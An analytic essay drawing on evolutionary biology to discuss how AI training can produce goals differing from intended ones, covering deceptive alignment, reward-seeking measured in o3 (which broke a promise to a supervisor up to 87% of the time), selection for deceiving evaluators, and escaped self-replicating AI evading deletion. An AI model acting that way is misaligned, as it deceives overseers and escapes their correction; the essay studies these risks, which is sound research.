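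Selection doesn't always produce optimizers; a plant grows towards light without comparing plans. But an agent that does plan can competently pursue the wrong objective in situations that never came up in training, which is worse than being confused. Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model whose objective differs from the training objective behaves well during training to avoid being changed.

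Human evolution shows that agents can adopt goals other than the one they were selected for. It is one example, so it is weak evidence of how often to expect this.

### Evolving what an agent likes

Experiments can show a gap developing between what agents are selected for and what they pursue. David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One stayed fixed for life and rated how good the creature's current situation was. The other chose actions and learned, during the creature's life, to choose those that raised the rating. Creatures that gathered enough energy had offspring, which inherited the networks their parents were born with but nothing their parents had learned. Ackley and Littman did not write a fitness function or decide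 what the creatures should like.

Populations that both evolved and learned survived better than those that did only one. The creatures pursued high ratings rather than descendants, and this worked because selection removed lineages whose ratings favored behavior that harmed them.

But selection did not preserve good ratings forever. As in Hinton and Nowlan's model, useful behaviour that creatures first had to learn could later become inborn. Ackley and Littman noticed that good inborn behaviour could then shield a bad rating network from selection. For example, a creature born with a strong tendency to flee predators could survive with a rating network that approved of them, as long as it did not have time to learn from those ratings. It would look well adapted, but if it lived longer or learned faster, it might start walking up to predators.

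In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which inner reward is best for a given measure of fitness. They tried many reward functions, gave each to a learning agent in a small grid world, and scored the agents by how often they were not hungry. The agents had to open boxes to get food. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through an agent's life.

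In the first half, when there was no food, an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from. The best reward function also rewarded opening boxes, so its agents already knew how to open them when the food arrived. In another world, agents had to drink before they could eat. Fitness depended only on hunger, but the best reward function also took thirst into account.

So the inner reward that gave agents the highest fitness was different from fitness itself. The worlds were tiny and people had listed the possible reward functions in advance, but the result is important because the search worked as Singh and colleagues intended and still found agents that valued opening boxes. Such an agent might keep opening boxes in a world where they were always empty.

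### Why short lives produce the gap

An agent with unlimited time, information and computing power could do no better than pursue fitness itself. But real agents have to learn within one lifetime, and fitness gives them very little to learn from.

Suppose people who prefer one food leave 2.2 surviving children on average, and people who prefer another leave 2.0. Could anyone find this out from experience? If the number of children varies as it would by chance (a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean), the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about

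$$n = \frac{4\,(2.2+2.0)}{(2.2-2.0)^2} = 420$$

lifetimes on each diet. One person gets one lifetime, and gets the result at the end of it. But selection can spread a heritable taste with a 10% advantage within about 50 generations, while no individual ever learns why the food is better.

The goal of spreading genes would also be hard to use, even if a brain contained it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers a baby that cares only about spreading its genes. If it stubbed its toe, it would have to work out how the injury affects its chances of having children decades later. Responding to pain takes far less computation. Until recently, nobody knew what a gene was, so the brain had no concept of genes that selection could attach a desire to.

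This suggests that the gap between the goal agents are selected for and the goals they adopt should be large when success comes late, depends mostly on luck, or involves something the agent has no concept of. It should be smaller when the agent gets quick, accurate feedback about what people care about. A language model can read about its own training, so at least the lack of a concept is a much weaker obstacle for it than it was for our ancestors.

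### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks people infer far too much from the human case. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly criticises the prediction that AI systems' capabilities will suddenly improve much faster than training improves them, as humans' capabilities did when civilisation took off. But the objection also applies to goals.

Evolution changes genomes, which specify how a brain grows, how it learns and roughly what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns its behaviour and most of its values over a lifetime. When the animal dies, almost all of that learning disappears, and selection slightly shifts which genomes are common in the next generation. AI training instead directly adjusts the parameters that produce behaviour, and the results accumulate in one network. A developer who sees unwanted behaviour can train against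 it straight away, but evolution could not change the brain of someone who had decided to use contraception.

A related objection is that the human case differs from that of the coin-collecting agent, which finished learning before the coin moved and carried its goal into the new environment. People who use contraception have old reward systems, but they grew up in the modern world and formed their goals and values there.

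I think the strongest reply is the coin itself.

Gradient training shaped that agent's behaviour directly, with no genome in between, and the agent still learned a different goal from the intended one. Running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not select for one over the other. An agent's goal can therefore differ from the intended one even without evolution's two levels, whenever both goals lead to the same behaviour in training.

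*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues more generally that a historical case can still be evidence even when we know the mechanism behind it and know that it differs from AI. Otherwise, almost no historical comparison would count as evidence. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight the human case deserves. It probably deserves little once there are direct experiments on AI systems.

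Which side is right depends on what selection acts on:

- **Evolved learners.** If selection acts on a learning rule and an inner reward, as in Ackley and Littman's world, the human analogy is close. The agents should be expected to like things that merely used to go along with success.
- **Evolved prompts.** The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market survived by making a profit, but they never learned the payment rule, and their prompts told them to be careful or brief. There is a gap between profit and brevity, but the inherited instructions are in plain English and anyone can read or replace them.
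- **Models trained by gradients.** Pope is mostly right about how these differ from evolution. Evolution strategies belong here too, because they change the same parameters that produce the behaviour. The gap can still open in the way it did with the coin, and a language model that learns from a long prompt or a stored memory brings back some of the two-level structure.

### Training as selection among behaviours

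Reinforcement learning is nevertheless closer to natural selection than Pope's contrast might suggest, if the population consists of a model's possible actions and not of models. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses a result that Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin published in 1997. Take an agent that picks action $i$ with probability $p_i$ and receives a reward $u$ between 0 and 1. It then raises $p_i$ by $\alpha u(1-p_i)$ and lowers the probability of every other action $j$ by $\alpha u\,p_j$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If action $i$ earns $r_i$ on average, the expected change in its probability is

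$$p_i\,\alpha r_i(1-p_i) - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j\,\alpha r_j\,p_i = \alpha\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all actions. This is the replicator equation with reward in place of fitness. With very small steps, the agent's probabilities follow it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) also applies the Price equation to language models, treating each pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of the population. In place of fitness it uses $\omega$, the pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The selection term is the covariance between $\omega$ and $s$, a score for how strongly the pair shows some trait. The transmission term is zero for traits visible in the answer, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose 40% of answers agree with a hint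 from the user, and a training step makes those answers 5% more likely on average. The covariance is $0.4 \times 1.05 - 0.4 = 0.02$, so the share rises to 42%.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned an answer suggested by someone else. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The team measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model's answers. Estimates from the Price equation closely followed the changes in this influence over 100 training steps.

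This agreement confirms that the terms can be estimated from samples. Estimating them can reveal that training is changing a trait nobody rewarded, but only after the step, because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model. Animal breeders call this kind of change a correlated response.

Forecasting needs a model of how training changes the probabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in several of the earlier experiments. If a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the sampled answers, and $\bar A$ is how far its reward lies above the group's average in standard deviations, then each batch adds

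$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A$$

to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. At the same advantage, a behaviour in 1% of answers gains a tenth as much as one in 10%. In the replicator equation both would grow at the same proportional rate. A rare behaviour therefore has an even harder start here than a rare mutant does, and what a model already tends to do before reinforcement learning matters a lot. The Beam team still found that the prevalence of behaviours relevant to safety could change dramatically during it, and that they could predict the changes better by combining a behaviour's starting prevalence with its advantage.

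### Models that side with their grader

So far this describes which behaviours spread, but it doesn't establish what a model is trying to achieve. The model may be trying to get a high score, in which case it would have adopted the criterion it was selected by as its goal. Hardly any humans have done the equivalent with evolution's criterion, which would mean wanting nothing except descendants. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the program or model that scores its answers.

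Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means exploiting a faulty score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it is not reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A model that decides against cheating on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs, were also reward hacking without seeking reward.

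A model that wants to satisfy its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code and another authority, such as the user, preferred an alternative. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. Using opposite sets helps rule out the explanation that the documents only made one style more familiar.

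They applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

In a more worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool. It could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

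| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time, the rate shown in the table. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but this honesty might disappear if the model decided that nobody was grading it.

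The method passes some sensible checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model to cheat on tests raised its preference for the grader's coding style from 33 to 86 points. It also reports results for three models, each trained to please a different authority (the user, the grader or the company's leaders). On short programming tasks, the largest differences favoured the authority each model was trained to please.

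However, the trend in o3 may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This might be because Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, but there are many other possible explanations. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that people used.

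### What varied training favours

The usual remedy for the coin problem is to vary the training environment, for example by placing the coin at random so that running right stops working. But an agent trained in many different environments may also gain more from a strategy that works in all of them, such as finding out what the grader wants.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for such effects, called the Trait Selection Decomposition. It splits the change in a trait's frequency into the contributions of different training pressures. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

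A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a habit for each of $K$ environments, and that each habit works only in its own. It also has a general strategy that works everywhere but starts with only a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a habit. Each round of training in an environment multiplies the weight of whatever works there by 1.1. After 200 rounds spread evenly over the environments, the weight of the general strategy relative to any one habit is

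$$10^{-5} \times 1.1^{\,200(1-1/K)}$$

With one environment, the ratio never changes. With two it reaches 0.14, with four about 16, and with ten about 280. The total amount of training is the same in each case, but with more environments each habit gets a smaller share of it, while the general strategy still gets all of it. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more careful toy model, where enough variety can make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start.

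The Price equation follows from definitions, so any correct account of the change in a visible trait must add up to the same covariance, however it divides that change into separate pressures. But the covariance alone is not enough to predict that variety favours reward-seeking. That also requires assumptions about which strategies work in which environments and how far reinforcement in one environment carries over to another.

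Those assumptions leave room for a better outcome, because doing what the user and developers intend is also a general strategy. In the example, it would gain as much from variety as reward-seeking, and if it started out more common, it would stay more common. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training. The improvements persisted when people tried to undermine them. This is good evidence that training can spread good behaviour widely, but weaker evidence about motives, since a model whose goal was to please graders might also do well on many of these tests.

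Reward-seeking and the intended behaviour differ only where the grader makes mistakes, and there the reward-seeker scores higher. Training against bad behaviour may then teach the model more about what graders detect without changing its goal. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that adding more kinds of training tasks will be enough to remove reward-seeking. Better graders would reduce its advantage, as would making the intended behaviour common before reinforcement learning starts.

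A model might also come to want something other than a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several related motivations, which carry different risks. For example, a model might want to be the version that developers keep and deploy. Such a model would give up reward on a task if scoring lower made developers more likely to choose it, so a test for reward-seeking could miss this motivation.

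## Controlled breeding and uncontrolled evolution

In controlled breeding, people decide which AI systems are copied. Even if a model's goal is to be the version developers keep, developers still make that decision. They can select for the wrong thing, but they can also change their criteria or stop breeding. In uncontrolled evolution, AI systems copy themselves and selection acts on them without human decisions. People no longer choose what selection favours, and they may not be able to stop it. Researchers disagree about how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution, and about whether competition between companies already has similar effects.

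### Competition among developers

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from each other, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data, and some spread more than others. He concludes that AI systems will evolve, and he thinks evolution usually produces selfish behaviour.

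By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, an AI system is more likely to survive if it is built so deeply into a company's operations that switching it off would be very disruptive. Similarly, an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it may earn its owner more money.

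Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks as well, because checks are slow and an AI system may go months without needing correction. Companies that keep the checks would lose business to those that don't. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, people would have less and less influence over the next generation. He sees an early sign of this in the move from chess programs whose rules engineers could inspect to language models with abilities their developers did not anticipate.

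That history shows that developers have accepted less understandable systems in return for better performance, but not that the systems have become more selfish. Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will usually change, but not in which direction. Hendrycks's argument also requires that selfish systems leave more copies than others do, which depends on who does the copying.

### The reply from dog breeding

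In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. People have bred many kinds of dog to be obedient, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Such selection can be harsh and still produce the opposite of selfishness.

They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. A population can satisfy the three conditions and still be far from a typical case of natural selection.

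Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from a typical case of evolution. Companies copy ideas from each other, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers make large changes instead of accumulating small mutations. Above all, people choose which systems to develop and release, with some idea of what they want. Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. Current AI is domesticated by this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

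Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also accept that AI systems reproducing without supervision could become selfish and dangerous. If very advanced systems instead designed their own successors, evolution would be deliberate rather than blind, but that would not help people control it.

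Another objection is that an AI system might understand what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness until after they have chosen the system. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. A Darwinian explanation would need deception to build up over generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

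Charles Ofria's digital organisms are a small example of something close to this. They evolved to pass his speed test but still copied themselves quickly outside it. They had no self-interest to hide, and Ofria noticed the problem only after it had evolved.

### Foxes bred for tameness

The best-known experiment on domestication began in the Soviet Union in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness. His team tested how each fox reacted when a person approached and tried to touch it, and bred only about the tamest tenth. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups actively sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. By the twentieth, 35% did. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more aggressive.

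Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, white patches or curled tails, although the team had selected only for behaviour. Many biologists thought these changes were by-products of selection for tameness. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected that the foxes came from stock that Canadian fur farmers had bred for decades, and that tame and spotted foxes had lived on those farms long before Belyaev's experiment. Selection for tameness may therefore not have caused the other changes. The criticism does not cast doubt on the increase in tameness, but it means Belyaev did not start with wild animals.

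Domestication doesn't always involve a breeder. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. Dogs, for instance, may have begun as wolves that fed on human waste, before anyone chose which of them bred. Domestication can also be reversed. *Getting Back to Nature* reviews cases of domesticated animals and plants that established themselves in the wild, even though domestication can make organisms less able to live there.

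Belyaev's fox experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that people can quickly change temperament by selecting for it. But his team could test tameness by reaching into a cage, and the foxes presumably didn't know what the test was for. AI developers are also trying to make their systems more intelligent at the same time, which Belyaev's team wasn't trying to do with the foxes.

### Selecting for intelligence

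In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon appear. They see a crucial difference between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it did in Tierra.

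They expect problems even with breeding. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which hardly affected people's ability to control the animals. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people's advantage in that ability is largely why they can control other species. Under the breeder's equation, if cognitive ability and controllability are negatively linked, selecting for ability will reduce controllability unless developers select for both.

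Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become no harder to control over decades of improvement, although they now play far better than any person. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it could not resist its users however well it played. Agents that write code and use the internet are a better test, and researchers would have to measure whether these agents become harder to control as they become more capable.

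In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an evolving system could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects. An AI system could also evolve faster than an organism, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design.

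An AI system might also borrow traits from other systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance from other lineages rather than through their own mutations. Boudry and Friederich cite such borrowing as a reason why AI evolution is less Darwinian. Both descriptions can be right, since borrowing blurs lines of descent but helps useful traits spread, including those that help a system escape control.

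The institute reports that the three researchers want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control, which they say must be absolute and complete.

### The dispute over how near the danger is

Boudry published a commentary on the paper, and the three researchers answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much can go wrong before it begins.

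Müller and colleagues first argue that breeders can only test how a complex AI system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Developers would need about 3 million tasks for a 95% chance, and those tasks would have to resemble real use.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without understanding their genetics. This is a good reason to think breeding can work without that knowledge. But breeders also learned from their mistakes. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Farmers can stop growing a poisonous potato, but learning from mistakes is acceptable only if the first failure does limited damage.

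Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceiving people would give AI systems leverage over them, which could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories the way human writers would. *Instrumental succession* explains apparent self-preservation similarly. Boudry adds that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

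This last claim is too strong. Developers keep and copy models that do well in tests, so a model that misleads its testers can gain copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that selection favours deception if fooling human evaluators increases fitness, and that more objective criteria could reduce this. (The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and systems in it can't adjust how they design their descendants in response to what people do.)

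Imitation also does not fully explain why OpenAI's o3 broke its promises. This behavior depended heavily on what the model had learned about its grader, though it may still have learned how to deceive from human writing.

The third question is how close AI systems are to reproducing on their own. Researchers have shown that current models can copy themselves without human help. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it makes the move to an ecosystem scenario possible. In their April paper, they described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, as a step towards that scenario. Boudry replies that the Darwin Gödel Machine is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring.

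He is right about that system, and copying alone is not enough for evolution. The copies would also have to keep finding computers to run on, and differ in heritable ways that affect how many further copies they make. Even then, evolution might be slow, as it was for Hintze's self-copying networks. But a capable system that escaped could do harm without evolving, so people may have less time to prepare than evolution would need.

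Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They say that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that precautions can cause harm too. He cites the premature deaths from fossil fuels that more nuclear power could have prevented, and the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots, which COVID caused far more often than the vaccine did.

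But Boudry also accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement therefore matters more for broader measures. Complete central control over copying would presumably end the free distribution of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would be a large loss, and a worst-case rule gives little help in deciding whether to accept it.

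### How complete control has to be

Imperfect control is itself dangerous because it favours whatever can evade it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a billion copies of an AI system have escaped, and 1,000 of them are harder to detect. Each attempt to remove them deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the others. If no copies reproduce between attempts, four attempts leave about 10 ordinary copies and 60 that are harder to detect.

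The total has still fallen from a billion to about 70. If the surviving type less than doubles between attempts, it will die out. If it more than doubles, the population will recover and consist almost entirely of copies that are hard to detect.

Epidemiologists describe such cases with a reproduction number, $R$. Here it is the average number of new copies that each escaped copy makes before someone deletes it. If $R$ is below 1, one escape produces on average

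$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

copies in total, including the first. That is 2 copies if $R$ is 0.5 and 10 if $R$ is 0.9. Each copy is another chance for a variant with an $R$ above 1 to appear, so it is much safer to keep $R$ far below 1 than just under it. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to keep every variant that arises below 1. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everybody, though smallpox could not redesign itself.

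Boudry expects a long arms race between escaped AI systems and their pursuers, like the one over computer viruses, in which neither side wins permanently. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but there are exceptions, especially when a parasite is new to its hosts. A fungus that spread around the world in the twentieth century has probably driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction. Boudry also mentions that our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction, though he thinks escaped AI systems would face competition from obedient ones. This competition would help only if the obedient systems were about as capable as the escaped ones and defenders could trust them.

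### Deciding when to worry

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and ecosystems useful, but say that regulators need a way to tell when a system is becoming able to evolve. They propose checking for five things:

- Can the system copy itself or start new instances on its own?
- Do changes to its memory, prompts, tools or code persist and pass to later versions?
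- Can it produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself?
- Do rewards, tests, sales or the need to avoid deletion favour some versions over others?
- Does it have access to the internet, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures?

The agents in the OpenLife experiment had lasting memories and internet access but did not reproduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced and selected new agents, but only through a program that people had set up. Neither had everything on the list, though someone could combine the two designs.

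Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's ancestry and limit its release. Systems should not acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke each variant. Rana and Singh call these limits thresholds, but most are prohibitions and none contains a number. One candidate for a numerical threshold is a value of $R$ measured in isolated networks. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach and derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Any such number would need updating as models improve, because a system that can't survive outside today may have a successor that can.

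### Customers as breeders

Most AI systems today spread because people buy or use them. This falls between controlled breeding and uncontrolled evolution, because people make each choice but no one chooses the combined effect. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process in farming, in which people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to.

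Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make products safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, since passengers avoid those with bad records, and regulation and better engineering have helped as well. Nuclear power has also become safer. But passengers hear about crashes, and regulators know the main ways a reactor can fail. AI systems have many more uses, and their failures can be harder to see. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy collapsed because payments depended on the length of answers, not on whether they were right.

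Customers may also select for faults they enjoy. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which makes the systems submissive instead of domineering. It identifies flattery as the danger, because a system that agrees with everything can reinforce unrealistic beliefs and make people more extreme. If so, selection can cause harm without making AI systems selfish, and a test for power-seeking would not detect the problem.

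Müller and colleagues point out that selection continues after a company releases a model. Online platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders, as with dogs, and thinks their different aims make it less likely that one selfish type will take over everywhere. That is plausible for traits on which users disagree, but if nearly all users prefer cheap, flattering systems, more breeders will not produce more variety in those traits.

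Whether anyone can change the direction of this process matters more for control than what we call it. Governments can partly redirect it by making companies liable for harm or requiring tests. People still choose which versions of an open-weight model to copy, but the original developer can't recall them, so copying can remain a human choice even after people have lost the ability to stop it.

### When selection rewards helping people

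*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines whether selection could favour AI behaviour that benefits people even if nobody fully controlled reproduction. It uses the kind of long-run growth argument that Lo and Zhao used for adaptation. In its model, people can influence AI reproduction by restoring systems after failures or giving more resources to systems whose behaviour they like.

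Evolution favours helpful behaviour only if that behaviour brings more copies to the lineage that shows it. Mutual benefit between people and AI systems is not enough, because a system that doesn't help people can still benefit from a society that other systems help to maintain.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each member of an AI lineage acts helpfully with probability $f$ and otherwise serves only its own growth. In a normal year, a helpful system leaves one copy and a self-serving one leaves two. In one year out of five, all systems fail, and only those that people restore survive. People restore a helpful system with probability $a$ and mistakenly restore a self-serving one with probability $1-a$. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

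$$0.8\ln(2-f) + 0.2\ln\big(af + (1-a)(1-f)\big)$$

If people never make mistakes, growth is highest when 40% of the lineage is helpful. If they are right 90% of the time, growth is highest at 30%. If they are right 75% of the time or less, growth is highest when none of the lineage is helpful.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* likewise reports that selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-serving behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either alone. It also reports that if people aren't accurate enough in choosing whom to help, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even if AI systems can't restore themselves.

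In the example, people would lose all their influence if self-serving systems could reliably restart on their own. So even partial control over reproduction can be valuable, as long as AI systems need something from people and people can tell which systems deserve it. Self-replication makes the systems less dependent on people, and deception makes it harder for people to tell which ones are deserving.

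### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey (2023) considers a closer relationship, in which humans and AI systems go through a major transition and reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. He argues that outside conditions, which he calls scaffolding, can start such a transition before the partners have evolved any way of reproducing together.

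He illustrates this with an experiment on two types of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. The researchers grew mixed communities in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green cells took over every community within 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture, which looked yellow, both types survived. The communities could not have reproduced as units without the wells and the researchers.

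Rainey imagines a similar process in people, in which society requires everyone to carry an AI device and each child's device receives the algorithms of the parents' devices. Families would then pass on combinations of genes and AI. If some combinations led to more children than others, selection would act on the combinations, and people and their devices might come to depend on each other so much that no one would need to enforce the requirement. Rainey thinks such a transition could begin soon and worries that someone might manipulate it for bad ends.

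*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) adds two other routes. AI systems that reproduce by themselves might form lasting partnerships with humans, much as free-living bacteria once became part of complex cells. Alternatively, central AI systems that never reproduce might change which human groups succeed. The second route would affect human evolution without creating a new individual, because humans and AI would not reproduce together as a unit.

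If AI passed from parent to child, inheritance could align its interests with those of humans, as it does for mitochondria and their hosts. But this is unlikely to happen with AI as companies provide it now. If every family uses the same few models and companies replace them every few months, children don't really inherit their parents' AI, and selection has almost no heritable differences between families to act on. Human generations also take decades, so companies' choices would change the models long before selection between families could. Even if inheritance did align the interests of humans and AI, people might not gain more control, because the shared interest would be in reproduction, and people want many things besides descendants.
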